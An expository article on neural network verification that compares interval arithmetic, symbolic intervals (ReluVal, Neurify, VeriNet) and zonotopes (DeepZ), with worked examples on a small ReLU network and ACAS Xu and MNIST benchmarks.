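# Symbolic intervals and zonotopes for verifying neural networks: precision, case splitting and the sizes they can handle

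## Bounding a network's output over a region of inputs

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some set. Such a set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing can check only a sample of them. The field borrows from formal methods, the older discipline of proving programs correct, but networks rarely come with the kind of specification that programs have. As Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, nobody can write down a formula that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, and if someone could, the network would probably be unnecessary. People can still formalise narrower requirements, such as that a slight change to a picture should not change its label, or that a collision-avoidance system should not order a sharp turn when the other aircraft is miles away.

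Each neuron in these networks takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and usually applies a fixed non-linear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A weighted sum plus a constant is linear in the loose sense used in this literature, and ReLU consists of two linear pieces that meet at zero. A whole ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into many regions and the network is linear on each one.

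### The problem and its three outcomes

A verification problem consists of a network f, an input region X and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The task is to show that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) put all the methods they survey in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* into this form. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, instead uses the vocabulary of program proofs, with a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. X is usually a box, with one interval per input, and Y is usually defined by a few linear inequalities between outputs.

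A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or leaves the property undecided. A counterexample is a concrete input in the region whose output breaks the property, and anybody can check it by running the network once.

The undecided cases come partly from running out of time and partly from approximation. Computing the exact set of outputs takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set lies inside Y, so does the true set, which completes the proof. If part of the larger set lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain no real outputs. The over-approximation error is the amount by which the computed range exceeds the true one.

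A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Enclosing the true outputs in a larger set keeps a verifier sound but makes it incomplete, unless a further step can remove the error. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but only some are complete. Soundness is the more important requirement because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one wastes effort on some true properties.

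### Why exact answers are expensive

Suppose a verifier has shown that the input to a ReLU stays between l and u over the whole region. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged. If u is at most 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and it acts as a linear function over the region. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, because some inputs may fall on one linear piece and some on the other.

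Fixing the sign of every unstable neuron's input makes the network linear and reduces the verification problem to a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. But n unstable neurons have up to 2^n combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10^90 for n = 300.

This is probably unavoidable in general. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that deciding whether some input in the region produces an output that satisfies given linear constraints is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest in a large class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them. They translated 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false makes every clause of a logical formula true, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". Each variable x becomes an input that should be 0 or 1, and 1 − x is its negation.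 For a clause with entries s, t and v, 1 − ReLU(1 − (s + t + v)) equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A last neuron adds up these clause values, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfied.

In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and closed gaps in the proof. A box can restrict an input to the range from 0 to 1 but not to the two end points, so the construction needs an extra component to rule out the values in between, which the original component failed to do. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are, if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed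 bound. The hardness therefore comes from the choice of whether each ReLU is on or off.

Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, eight simple queries on two networks of 300 ReLUs each, with a limit of four hours per query. It solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the three it solved were the only ones where it could avoid splitting into cases.

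*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no fast bounding method can guarantee tight bounds on every network. Such a method can still give tight bounds on many of the networks that people want to verify, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

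### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic is the bounding method that needs the least computation. It replaces each value in the network with a lower and an upper bound and computes these bounds layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights; the upper bound does the reverse. Because ReLU is nondecreasing, it maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The method takes only a few times as much computation as evaluating the network once, and the resulting interval always contains the true range.

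The output range computed by interval arithmetic is often far too wide. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, shows why with a small example. An input x in [0, 1] feeds two neurons that compute 2x and −x, and the output adds them, so f(x) = 2x − x = x and the true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds 2x by [0, 2] and −x by [−1, 0], and adding the two gives [−1, 2]. For the output to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, but the intervals don't record that both neurons receive the same x. This is called the dependency problem, and it affects every layer of a real network, since all the neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs.

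The loss can prevent a proof from succeeding. In a second example from Wang and colleagues, a toy network computes a steering angle from an intruder's distance x in [4, 6] and angle of approach y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. Intervals bound the hidden neurons by [11, 27] and [5, 11], and hence the output by [0, 22]. These bounds cannot settle whether the angle stays below 20, even though the output equals x + 2y and never exceeds 16.

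### A running example

Neither of those examples has an unstable neuron, and unstable neurons are where the better methods also lose precision. The following network, invented for illustration, has two, and it will serve for comparing methods from here on. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes

a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2,

and applies ReLU to both. The second layer computes

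p = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + 3 and q = ReLU(a) + 3,

and again applies ReLU to both. The output is ReLU(p) − ReLU(q).

Both p and q are at least 3, so the second pair of ReLUs changes nothing and the output is p − q. The terms ReLU(a) and 3 cancel, leaving ReLU(b). Since b ranges from −2 (at x1 = −1, x2 = 1) to 2 (at x1 = 1, x2 = −1), the true range of the output is [0, 2].

Interval arithmetic goes through the same network as follows.

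| Quantity | Interval computation | Result | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = x1 + x2 | [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| b = x1 − x2 | [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| ReLU(a) | [max(0, −2), max(0, 2)] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(b) | [max(0, −2), max(0, 2)] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| p, and ReLU(p) | [0, 2] + [0, 2] + 3 | [3, 7] | [3, 5] |
| q, and ReLU(q) | [0, 2] + 3 | [3, 5] | [3, 5] |
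| output | [3 − 5, 7 − 3] | [−2, 4] | [0, 2] |

The computed range is three times as wide as the true one. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 3. This is true by a clear margin, but plain intervals cannot prove it.

The bounds are exact up to the first layer's ReLUs, and the errors start at p. For p to reach 7, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) would both have to equal 2, but a = 2 requires x2 = 1 and b = 2 requires x2 = −1. When a and b are both positive, their sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2, so p never exceeds 5. The subtraction adds more error. ReLU(a) appears in both p and q and should cancel, but the lower bound of −2 combines a p in which ReLU(a) is 0 with a q in which ReLU(a) is 2.

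A better method has to track the dependencies that neurons share. Symbolic intervals do this with linear functions of the inputs, and zonotopes do it with noise terms common to all the neurons. On this network, both methods have to handle a and b, whose ReLUs bend in the middle of their input ranges. The constant 3 keeps the neurons p and q stable.

### Splitting into cases

When a bound over the whole region fails to prove a property, bounds over parts of the region may succeed. Most complete verifiers use this idea in a loop called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which starts with just the whole region, and bounds the output over one case at a time. If the bounds satisfy the property, it closes the case. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the case into smaller ones that together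 cover it and adds them to the list. The property is proved once the list is empty, and remains undecided if the time limit expires first. The cases may be smaller boxes (input splitting) or the two signs of a ReLU's input (neuron splitting). The loop is sound as long as the bounds are sound and the cases leave no gap. Its running time depends heavily on the bounds, since tighter bounds close cases earlier but usually take longer to compute.

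### Two kinds of test problem

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from a set of small networks built for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system under development. ACAS Xu advises an aircraft on how to turn when another comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics hardware. As Katz and colleagues describe, an early prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLU neurons in all, and five outputs that score the advisories "clear of conflict", weak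 left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and most later verifiers have been tested on them. One property covers a distant, much slower intruder. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at most 60 feet per second, and the aircraft itself is flying at least 1,145 feet per second, then the score for "clear of conflict" should be at most 1,500. Their verifier, Reluplex, proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours of computation and 1.5 million case splits, and timed out on the other four.

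The ten properties produced all three outcomes. Reluplex proved that one network always advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaches from the left. It timed out on the claim that another network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, a property whose region spans the full range of angles. It also found an input on which a third network's output differed from the lookup table's, confirming a discrepancy already suspected from simulations. A counterexample does not always mean that the network is bad. One property failed on 35 of the 36 networks it covers, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, which the property had not allowed for. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

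The other common test is local robustness, mostly of image classifiers. A network is locally robust at a given input, for a given radius, if it assigns the same label to every input whose values each differ from the original's by at most that radius. The input region is then a box centred on the image. The property holds if the score of the right label exceeds every other score throughout the box, so it depends on differences between outputs, like p − q in the running example. A verifier that bounds the scores separately loses track of how they depend on the same inputs.

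Such a proof covers only one image and its neighbourhood, so each image needs its own. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which compares two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs, but they proved it only for small networks.

The radius greatly affects how long verification takes, because a wider region tends to leave more neurons unstable. When Katz and colleagues checked local robustness on one of the ACAS Xu networks, the proof at one test point took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a radius of 0.1.

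Work on images usually starts with MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Albarghouthi's example of a robustness property lets each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 25 steps out of 255. The region is then a box with 784 dimensions, fairly narrow in each, whereas an ACAS Xu region has at most five dimensions, some of which may span nearly the sensor's full range.

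## Symbolic intervals: linear bounds in terms of the inputs

A symbolic interval bounds a neuron's value from below and above with two linear functions of the network's inputs, valid everywhere in the input region. Plain interval arithmetic keeps only two numbers per neuron, which cannot express that several neurons depend on the same inputs. When a later neuron combines earlier ones, the verifier adds their linear functions as formulas, so terms in the same input can cancel before it computes any numbers.

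ReluVal and Neurify, two 2018 verifiers from the same group at Columbia University, made this representation popular. For most unstable neurons, ReluVal replaces the linear bounds with constants, whereas Neurify keeps bounds that are linear in the inputs.

### ReluVal's propagation rule

A first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs, so before its ReLU both equations simply equal that sum. In later layers the sign of each weight matters, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one. Let L and U be the lists of lower and upper equations after the previous layer's ReLUs. Let W₊ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, W₋ the same matrix with its positive entries set to zero, and c the added constants. Wang and colleagues compute the new equations as

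L′ = W₊L + W₋U + c and U′ = W₊U + W₋L + c.

These are the rules of interval arithmetic with equations in place of numbers.

To tell whether a ReLU is stable, ReluVal needs the smallest and largest values of its equations over the region. These are easy to find exactly for a linear function on a box. The minimum occurs when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit, and the maximum occurs at the opposite limits. Concretization means replacing an equation with such a number, which discards the equation's dependence on the inputs.

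ReluVal then updates the two equations of each neuron according to their ranges:

| Range over the input region | Lower equation after the ReLU | Upper equation after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| upper equation never above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower equation never below 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| lower equation goes below 0, upper equation always above 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| lower equation goes below 0, upper equation takes both signs | 0 | its maximum, a constant |

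An upper equation can therefore be kept unchanged at an unstable neuron only if its minimum over the region is above zero. A ReLU outputs the larger of zero and its input, so an upper equation that stays positive also bounds the output, but one that falls below zero somewhere is not an upper bound there.

An unstable neuron's upper equation can stay positive over the whole input range only in layers after the first one with unstable neurons. Up to and including that first layer, each neuron's lower and upper equations are the same, so a neuron whose upper equation stayed positive would be stable. In later layers the two can differ. Suppose x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], one first-layer neuron outputs x1 + 3, and another outputs ReLU(x1 − x2), which ReluVal has concretized to [0, 2]. A second-layer neuron takes the first output and subtracts three times the second. Its lower equation is x1 + 3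 − 6 = x1 − 3, with range [−4, −2], and its upper equation is x1 + 3, with range [2, 4]. The neuron is unstable because its computed input range is [−4, 4], but ReluVal still passes x1 + 3 on to the next layer, where x1 may cancel.

The steering example, where plain intervals gave [0, 22], is a best case for the method. ReluVal gives the two hidden neurons the equations 2x + 3y and x + y. With x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], their minima are 11 and 5, so both ReLUs are stable and leave the equations unchanged. The output neuron subtracts the second equation from the first, which gives x + 2y for both bounds. This ranges from 4 + 2 = 6 to 6 + 10 = 16, which proves that the angle stays below 20.

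The range [6, 16] is also the true one. Whenever every neuron is stable, the lower and upper equations stay equal all the way to the output, and symbolic intervals are exact. Unstable neurons can make them much less precise. In the running example, a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2]. Both neurons are in the first layer, so ReluVal cannot keep either upper equation and replaces each neuron's equations with the constants 0 and 2. The rest of the calculation is the same as with plain intervals and gives the same output range, [−2, 4]. ReluVal gains no precision here because it discards every equation before the layer in which terms could cancel.

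Keeping the equations takes more memory and arithmetic than keeping a plain interval, which needs two numbers per neuron. Each neuron has two equations, each with one coefficient per input and a constant. That makes 12 numbers per neuron for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and 1,570 for a network that reads 784-pixel MNIST images.

### Neurify's symbolic linear relaxation

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, kept an equation at unstable neurons too. They called this method symbolic linear relaxation and implemented it in Neurify.

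Take an unstable neuron whose input z ranges from l to u. The graph of ReLU is flat at zero from l to 0 and then climbs to height u. Because the graph only ever bends upwards, the straight line between its end points lies on or above it. This line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), so its slope is u/(u − l), and it gives the upper bound

ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

For the lower bound, Neurify shifts the same line down until it passes through the origin:

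ReLU(z) ≥ u/(u − l) · z.

The slope lies between 0 and 1, so the lower line is at most z when z is positive and below zero when z is negative, which makes it a valid bound. Neurify then substitutes the neuron's equation, which the paper calls Eq, for z. The ReLU's output lies between u/(u − l) · Eq and u/(u − l) · (Eq − l), and both bounds still depend on the inputs.

Each line has a maximum error of −lu/(u − l). The upper line reaches it at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs zero, and the lower line reaches it at both ends of the range. For a neuron with range [−2, 2], the maximum error is 1, while ReluVal's constant upper bound of 2 is too high by 2 wherever z is negative.

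No other straight line has a smaller worst error. The height of a line at zero is a weighted average of its heights at l and u, with weights u/(u − l) and −l/(u − l). An upper bound must have height at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so its height at zero is at least −lu/(u − l). The true output there is 0, so the error is at least that large. Wang and colleagues prove the same for lower bounds. But their criterion applies to each neuron separately, and the line with the smallest worst error at each neuron may not give the tightest bound on the output.

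Ehlers's earlier relaxation, from 2017, fits the ReLU more closely. It encloses the graph in a triangle bounded by the same upper line and two lower lines, 0 and z. For a range of [−2, 2], the triangle has an area of 2, Neurify's strip between parallel lines has an area of 4, and ReluVal's rectangle has an area of 8. But a symbolic interval stores only one lower equation per neuron, so it cannot represent both lower sides of the triangle. Ehlers instead passed the constraints to a linear programming solver.

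On the running example, the slope for both a and b is 2/(2 + 2) = ½, and Neurify's equations are as follows.

| Quantity | Lower equation | Upper equation | Computed range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a) | (x1 + x2)/2 | (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(b) | (x1 − x2)/2 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| p, and ReLU(p) | x1 + 3 | x1 + 5 | [2, 6] | [3, 5] |
| q, and ReLU(q) | (x1 + x2)/2 + 3 | (x1 + x2)/2 + 4 | [2, 5] | [3, 5] |
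| output | (x1 − x2)/2 − 1 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 2 | [−2, 3] | [0, 2] |

The input x2 cancels in the equations for p, which lowers p's upper bound from 7 to 6. The output's upper bound falls from 4 to 3. This doesn't quite prove that the output stays below 3, because the bound still allows 3 itself.

In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper equations differ, and Neurify relaxes each over its own range. This is valid because ReLU is nondecreasing, so if the input lies between the two equations, the output lies between their ReLUs. An equation that is never positive becomes 0, one that is never negative is unchanged, and one that takes both signs gets its own sloping line.

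Suppose the lower equation ranges over [−3, 1] and the upper one over [−1, 3]. Using the combined range [−3, 3] for both would add an error of up to 9/6 = 1.5 to each equation. Using their separate ranges adds at most 0.75 to each.

### Are symbolic bounds always tighter than plain ones?

In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues state that the symbolic bounds always lie inside the bounds from plain interval arithmetic. This is true for ReluVal's own rule and can be proved layer by layer. Suppose the claim holds for the outputs of one layer. A weighted sum of equations takes its minimum at a single point of the region, whereas plain arithmetic adds up worst cases that may occur at different points, so the symbolic minimum cannot be lower than the plain one. The same argument applies to maxima. At an unstable neuron, ReluVal raises the lower bound to 0, which is also the plain lower bound,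 and leaves the maximum of the upper equation unchanged. The claim therefore holds for the next layer too.

Neurify's rule can give looser bounds than plain intervals. For a single ReLU with an input z in [−1, 1], plain intervals give the exact output range [0, 1]. Neurify's lower equation is z/2, whose minimum is −½, so its range is [−½, 1]. In general, the lower line gives an unstable ReLU a minimum of lu/(u − l), which is negative, although no ReLU can output a negative number. In the running example, the same effect reduces the lower bounds of p and q from 3 to 2.

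Henriksen's (2019) master's thesis, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, describes a network where the final bounds are also worse. An input x in [−1, 1] passes through one ReLU, with output h. Two more neurons compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), and the network adds their outputs. Since h is never negative, ReLU(−h) is always zero and the true output range is [0, 1], which plain intervals find exactly.

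Neurify's rule bounds h by x/2 and x/2 + ½. For ReLU(h), the lower equation takes both signs and becomes x/4, while the upper one is never negative and stays as it is. For ReLU(−h), the lower equation −x/2 − ½ is never positive and becomes 0, while the upper one, −x/2, becomes −x/4 + ¼. The sum lies between x/4 and x/4 + ¾, so the computed range is [−¼, 1]. (Henriksen's own worked figures give 5/4 as the upper end, but they contain two slips: they take the minimum of x/2 + ½ to be −½ instead of 0, and they use ½ where the last relaxation should add ¼.)

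Henriksen explains that this is because plain intervals amount to enclosing the ReLU between two flat lines at heights 0 and u. Neurify's strip covers a smaller area than this rectangle but is not contained in it. He adds that symbolic intervals usually give much better bounds on all but the smallest networks.

A negative lower bound can also make a stable neuron in a later layer look unstable. The constant 3 in the running example prevents this. Without it, plain intervals would bound p by [0, 4], which shows that its ReLU is stable. Neurify's equations would be x1 and x1 + 2, with a range of [−1, 3], and the verifier would relax the neuron unnecessarily. A simple remedy is to compute plain intervals as well and use the better of the two bounds for each neuron. This adds little computation compared with the equations.

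### Measured gains in 2018

Wang and colleagues report in their introduction that ReluVal's symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. In their evaluation, they measure the benefit indirectly, by how finely ReluVal had to divide the input region before it could decide a property. Symbolic intervals reduced the average number of successive halvings by up to 49.28%. These averages are a poor guide to any one problem, because the gain depends on how many neurons are stable and can be zero, as in the running example.

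Wang and colleagues report that Neurify's symbolic linear relaxation removes on average 59.64% more error than ReluVal's rule. Multiplying the two percentages to get a combined reduction would be a mistake, because the papers don't show that both refer to the same networks and regions.

The clearest measurements are the average widths of the output ranges on three fully connected MNIST networks, measured with 100 random images and radii of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 25.

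| ReLU neurons | Width with interval arithmetic | Width with symbolic linear relaxation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 111.87 | 52.22 | 53% |
| 100 | 230.27 | 101.72 | 56% |
| 1,024 | 1,271.19 | 624.27 | 51% |

The paper describes these as improvements of 114%, 126% and 104%, because it divides the saving by the new width rather than the old one. The new widths are roughly half the old ones. The error may have shrunk by a larger fraction, since each width also includes the true range, which no method can reduce. The baseline is also somewhat unclear, because the table labels it "naive interval arithmetic" but cites the ReluVal paper, which contains both plain and symbolic intervals.

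Halving the width is an improvement, but the bounds on the largest network were still about twelve times as wide as those on the smallest. An average over such different radii also doesn't show how the width depends on the radius. The number of properties the bounds can prove is more directly relevant than their width. When Wang and colleagues put the new relaxation into ReluVal without changing its splitting method, ReluVal decided about 15% more MNIST cases on average within ten minutes.

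### Dependencies between hidden neurons

Neurify's equations record how neurons depend on the inputs but not how they depend on hidden neurons. In the running example, ReLU(a) still doesn't cancel in the output, because the output's upper bound uses the upper equation of p, which replaces ReLU(a) with its upper line, and the lower equation of q, which replaces it with its lower line. ReLU(a) can't be on both lines for the same input. The lines are 1 apart, so the computed maximum of 3 is 1 more than the true maximum.

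Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, trace the same contradiction through a larger example. It arises from a milder form of the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. Plain intervals allow each input to take different values in different neurons. Symbolic intervals prevent this, but they still allow each unstable neuron to take a different value in each place where later layers use it.

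### Error-based symbolic intervals

A third version, error-based symbolic interval propagation, stores one equation per neuron and a separate error term for every earlier unstable neuron. According to *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023), the method first appeared in Neurify's code, without a publication. Henriksen and Lomuscio described it in a 2020 conference paper, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, which has the same title as the thesis, and used it in their verifier VeriNet. Test results for "Neurify" may therefore come from a program that computes its bounds differently from the 2018 paper.

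The equation gives the input a neuron would receive if every earlier unstable neuron were on its lower line. Each error term is the amount that input would change if one of those earlier neurons moved to its upper line instead. For ReLU the two lines are parallel, so the vertical distance between them is constant at −lu/(u − l).

Henriksen and Lomuscio process each layer in four steps:

1. Find the range of each neuron's input. The lower end is the minimum of the equation plus all negative error terms, and the upper end is its maximum plus all positive ones.
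2. For each unstable neuron, multiply the equation and all its existing error terms by the slope u/(u − l). A stable neuron keeps them unchanged if its input is never negative, and otherwise sets them to zero.
3. Give each unstable neuron a new error term of size −lu/(u − l).
4. Multiply the equations and the error terms by the next layer's weights, and add the constants to the equations.

In the last step, error terms from the same neuron add up with their signs, so they can cancel as the inputs do. Positive and negative weights also don't need to be separated, because each neuron has only one equation. In the running example, the slopes are ½ and the new error terms are 1.

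| Quantity | Equation | Error term from a | Error term from b | Computed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a) | (x1 + x2)/2 | 1 | 0 | [−1, 2] |
| ReLU(b) | (x1 − x2)/2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 2] |
| p, and ReLU(p) | x1 + 3 | 1 | 1 | [2, 6] |
| q, and ReLU(q) | (x1 + x2)/2 + 3 | 1 | 0 | [2, 5] |
| output | (x1 − x2)/2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 2] |

The ranges of p and q are the same as in Neurify, but the error term from a is 1 in both, so it cancels in the output. This shrinks the output's range from [−2, 3] to [−1, 2]. The upper bound is now exact and proves that the output stays below 3. The remaining error comes from b, whose lower line goes down to −1.

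The order of operations matters for local robustness, where the verifier has to show that one output always exceeds another. Suppose p and q are the network's final scores and we want to bound p − q. Subtracting their computed ranges gives [−3, 4]. Subtracting their symbolic bounds, with the error terms already summed into them, gives [−2, 3]. If the verifier instead subtracts the error terms neuron by neuron before summing them, it gets [−1, 2]. Henriksen and Lomuscio use this last calculation in VeriNet. It is sound because, for any given input, each earlier neuron has a single value between its two bounding lines, and both outputs depend on that same value.

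The method also has to store a table of error terms, with one column for each earlier neuron. In the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, each of the 50 neurons can have up to 250 error terms, in addition to an equation of only six numbers. Stable neurons introduce no error, so the table is much smaller when few neurons are unstable.

The error-based method also has to use the same slope for both lines, computed from one combined range, which can make a bound looser. Consider again the neuron whose lower equation ranges over [−3, 1] and whose upper equation ranges over [−1, 3]. Neurify treats the equations separately, so the lower one gets a slope of ¼ and the output has a minimum of −¾. The error-based method uses the range [−3, 3] and a slope of ½, which gives a minimum of −1.5. Neither method is better in every case, although Henriksen finds the error-based bounds significantly tighter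 in practice. On the small network from his thesis, they are [−1/6, 1], which is tighter than Neurify's [−¼, 1] but still looser than the bounds from plain intervals.

VeriNet has since grown into a larger tool. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), a report on a yearly contest between verifiers, describes it as a complete verifier that still computes its bounds with symbolic intervals. The public code is older than the version that competed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still lists VeriNet among the established verifiers.

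Kern and colleagues track hidden neurons in another way, using fresh variables, which doesn't require parallel lines. The idea comes from earlier work on proving two networks equivalent. The verifier stores the bounds of a chosen neuron and treats its output as a new input. In the running example, let s stand for ReLU(a). Then p is s + ReLU(b) + 3 and q is s + 3, and s cancels in the output. The bounds on ReLU(b) need not be parallel, so the verifier can use 0 as the lower bound and keep (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 as the upper bound, which gives the exact range, [0, 2].

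In larger networks, the verifier has to choose which neurons get a new variable, because each variable lengthens all later equations. Replacing a neuron's equation with a variable also hides its terms, so an x1 in that equation can no longer cancel against an x1 elsewhere until the verifier substitutes the stored bounds back. Kern and colleagues therefore limit the number of variables and give priority to neurons with wide ranges.

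## Zonotopes: one linear form with shared error terms

Error-based symbolic intervals store an equation in the inputs for each neuron and a separate table of error terms from unstable neurons. A zonotope combines both in one formula. Each input varies within its interval, and each unstable neuron's error within a known range. The verifier represents each variation by a noise term, an unknown number between −1 and 1, so a neuron's value is a single linear function of noise terms.

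### Affine forms and generators

An affine form is an expression

x = c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₘεₘ,

where c is a fixed number called the centre, each noise term ε ranges over [−1, 1], and the weights g are fixed. An input that ranges over [l, u] becomes (l + u)/2 + ε·(u − l)/2. In the steering example, the distance in [4, 6] becomes 5 + ε₁ and the angle in [1, 5] becomes 3 + 2ε₂.

When each neuron in a layer has an affine form and all the forms share the same noise terms, the zonotope is the set of all combinations of values the neurons can take as the noise terms range over [−1, 1]. A generator is the list of one noise term's weights across the layer's neurons. Each point of the zonotope can be reached from the centre by moving along each generator, forwards or backwards, by at most its full length. A zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre.

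In the running example, x1 = ε₁ and x2 = ε₂, so a = ε₁ + ε₂ and b = ε₁ − ε₂. The generators are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the zonotope is a square with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Its area is 8, half that of the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] that interval arithmetic uses. Interval arithmetic bounded p by 7 because the box includes the point (2, 2), which is outside the zonotope.

The range of a neuron is easy to read off its affine form. The maximum occurs when every noise term with a positive weight is 1 and every one with a negative weight is −1, and the minimum occurs at the opposite signs. The range is therefore

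[c − (|g₁| + … + |gₘ|), c + (|g₁| + … + |gₘ|)].

As with error-based symbolic intervals, it helps to subtract outputs before computing ranges. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives an example with two outputs, y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁. Their ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], don't show whether y₀ is always at most y₁. But y₀ − y₁ = 2ε₀ − 2, which ranges over [−4, 0], so y₀ is always at most y₁. PyRAT, a verifier developed at the French research organisation CEA, adds a last layer to the network to compute such differences.

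Linear layers add no approximation error. Let c be the vector of centres and G the matrix whose columns are the generators. If the layer computes Wx + d, the new centre is Wc + d and the new generators are the columns of WG. This describes exactly the image of the old zonotope, with the same noise terms. Any error from earlier ReLUs remains, though, because the old zonotope may already contain points that no input produces.

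### The ReLU rule

The usual rule for unstable neurons comes from DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). For an input z between l and u, DeepZ uses Neurify's strip, with slope λ = u/(u − l), but describes it by its middle line and half its height. With

μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

the middle line is λz + μ, and the graph of ReLU never strays further than μ from it. For every z in the range there is therefore some number ε_new in [−1, 1] for which

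ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μ·ε_new.

The verifier first computes the bounds l and u from the neuron's affine form, and it treats stable neurons exactly. For an unstable neuron, it multiplies the centre and all the weights by λ, adds μ to the centre, and adds a new noise term with weight μ. Only this neuron has the new term at first, but the next linear layer spreads the term to every neuron that depends on this one. AI2, an earlier zonotope verifier, instead splits the set at zero and joins the two pieces again, which Singh and colleagues found slower and less precise.

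In the running example, a and b both range over [−2, 2], so λ = ½ and μ = ½. Neuron a introduces the error term ε₃, and neuron b introduces ε₄.

| Quantity | Centre | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | Computed range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| b | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| ReLU(a) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(b) | ½ | ½ | −½ | 0 | ½ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
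| p, and ReLU(p) | 4 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | [2, 6] | [3, 5] |
| q, and ReLU(q) | 3½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | [2, 5] | [3, 5] |
| output | ½ | ½ | −½ | 0 | ½ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |

The noise term ε₃ has weight ½ in both p and q, so it cancels in the output along with the rest of ReLU(a). This leaves the affine form of ReLU(b), whose range is [−1, 2]. This range proves that the output stays below 3.

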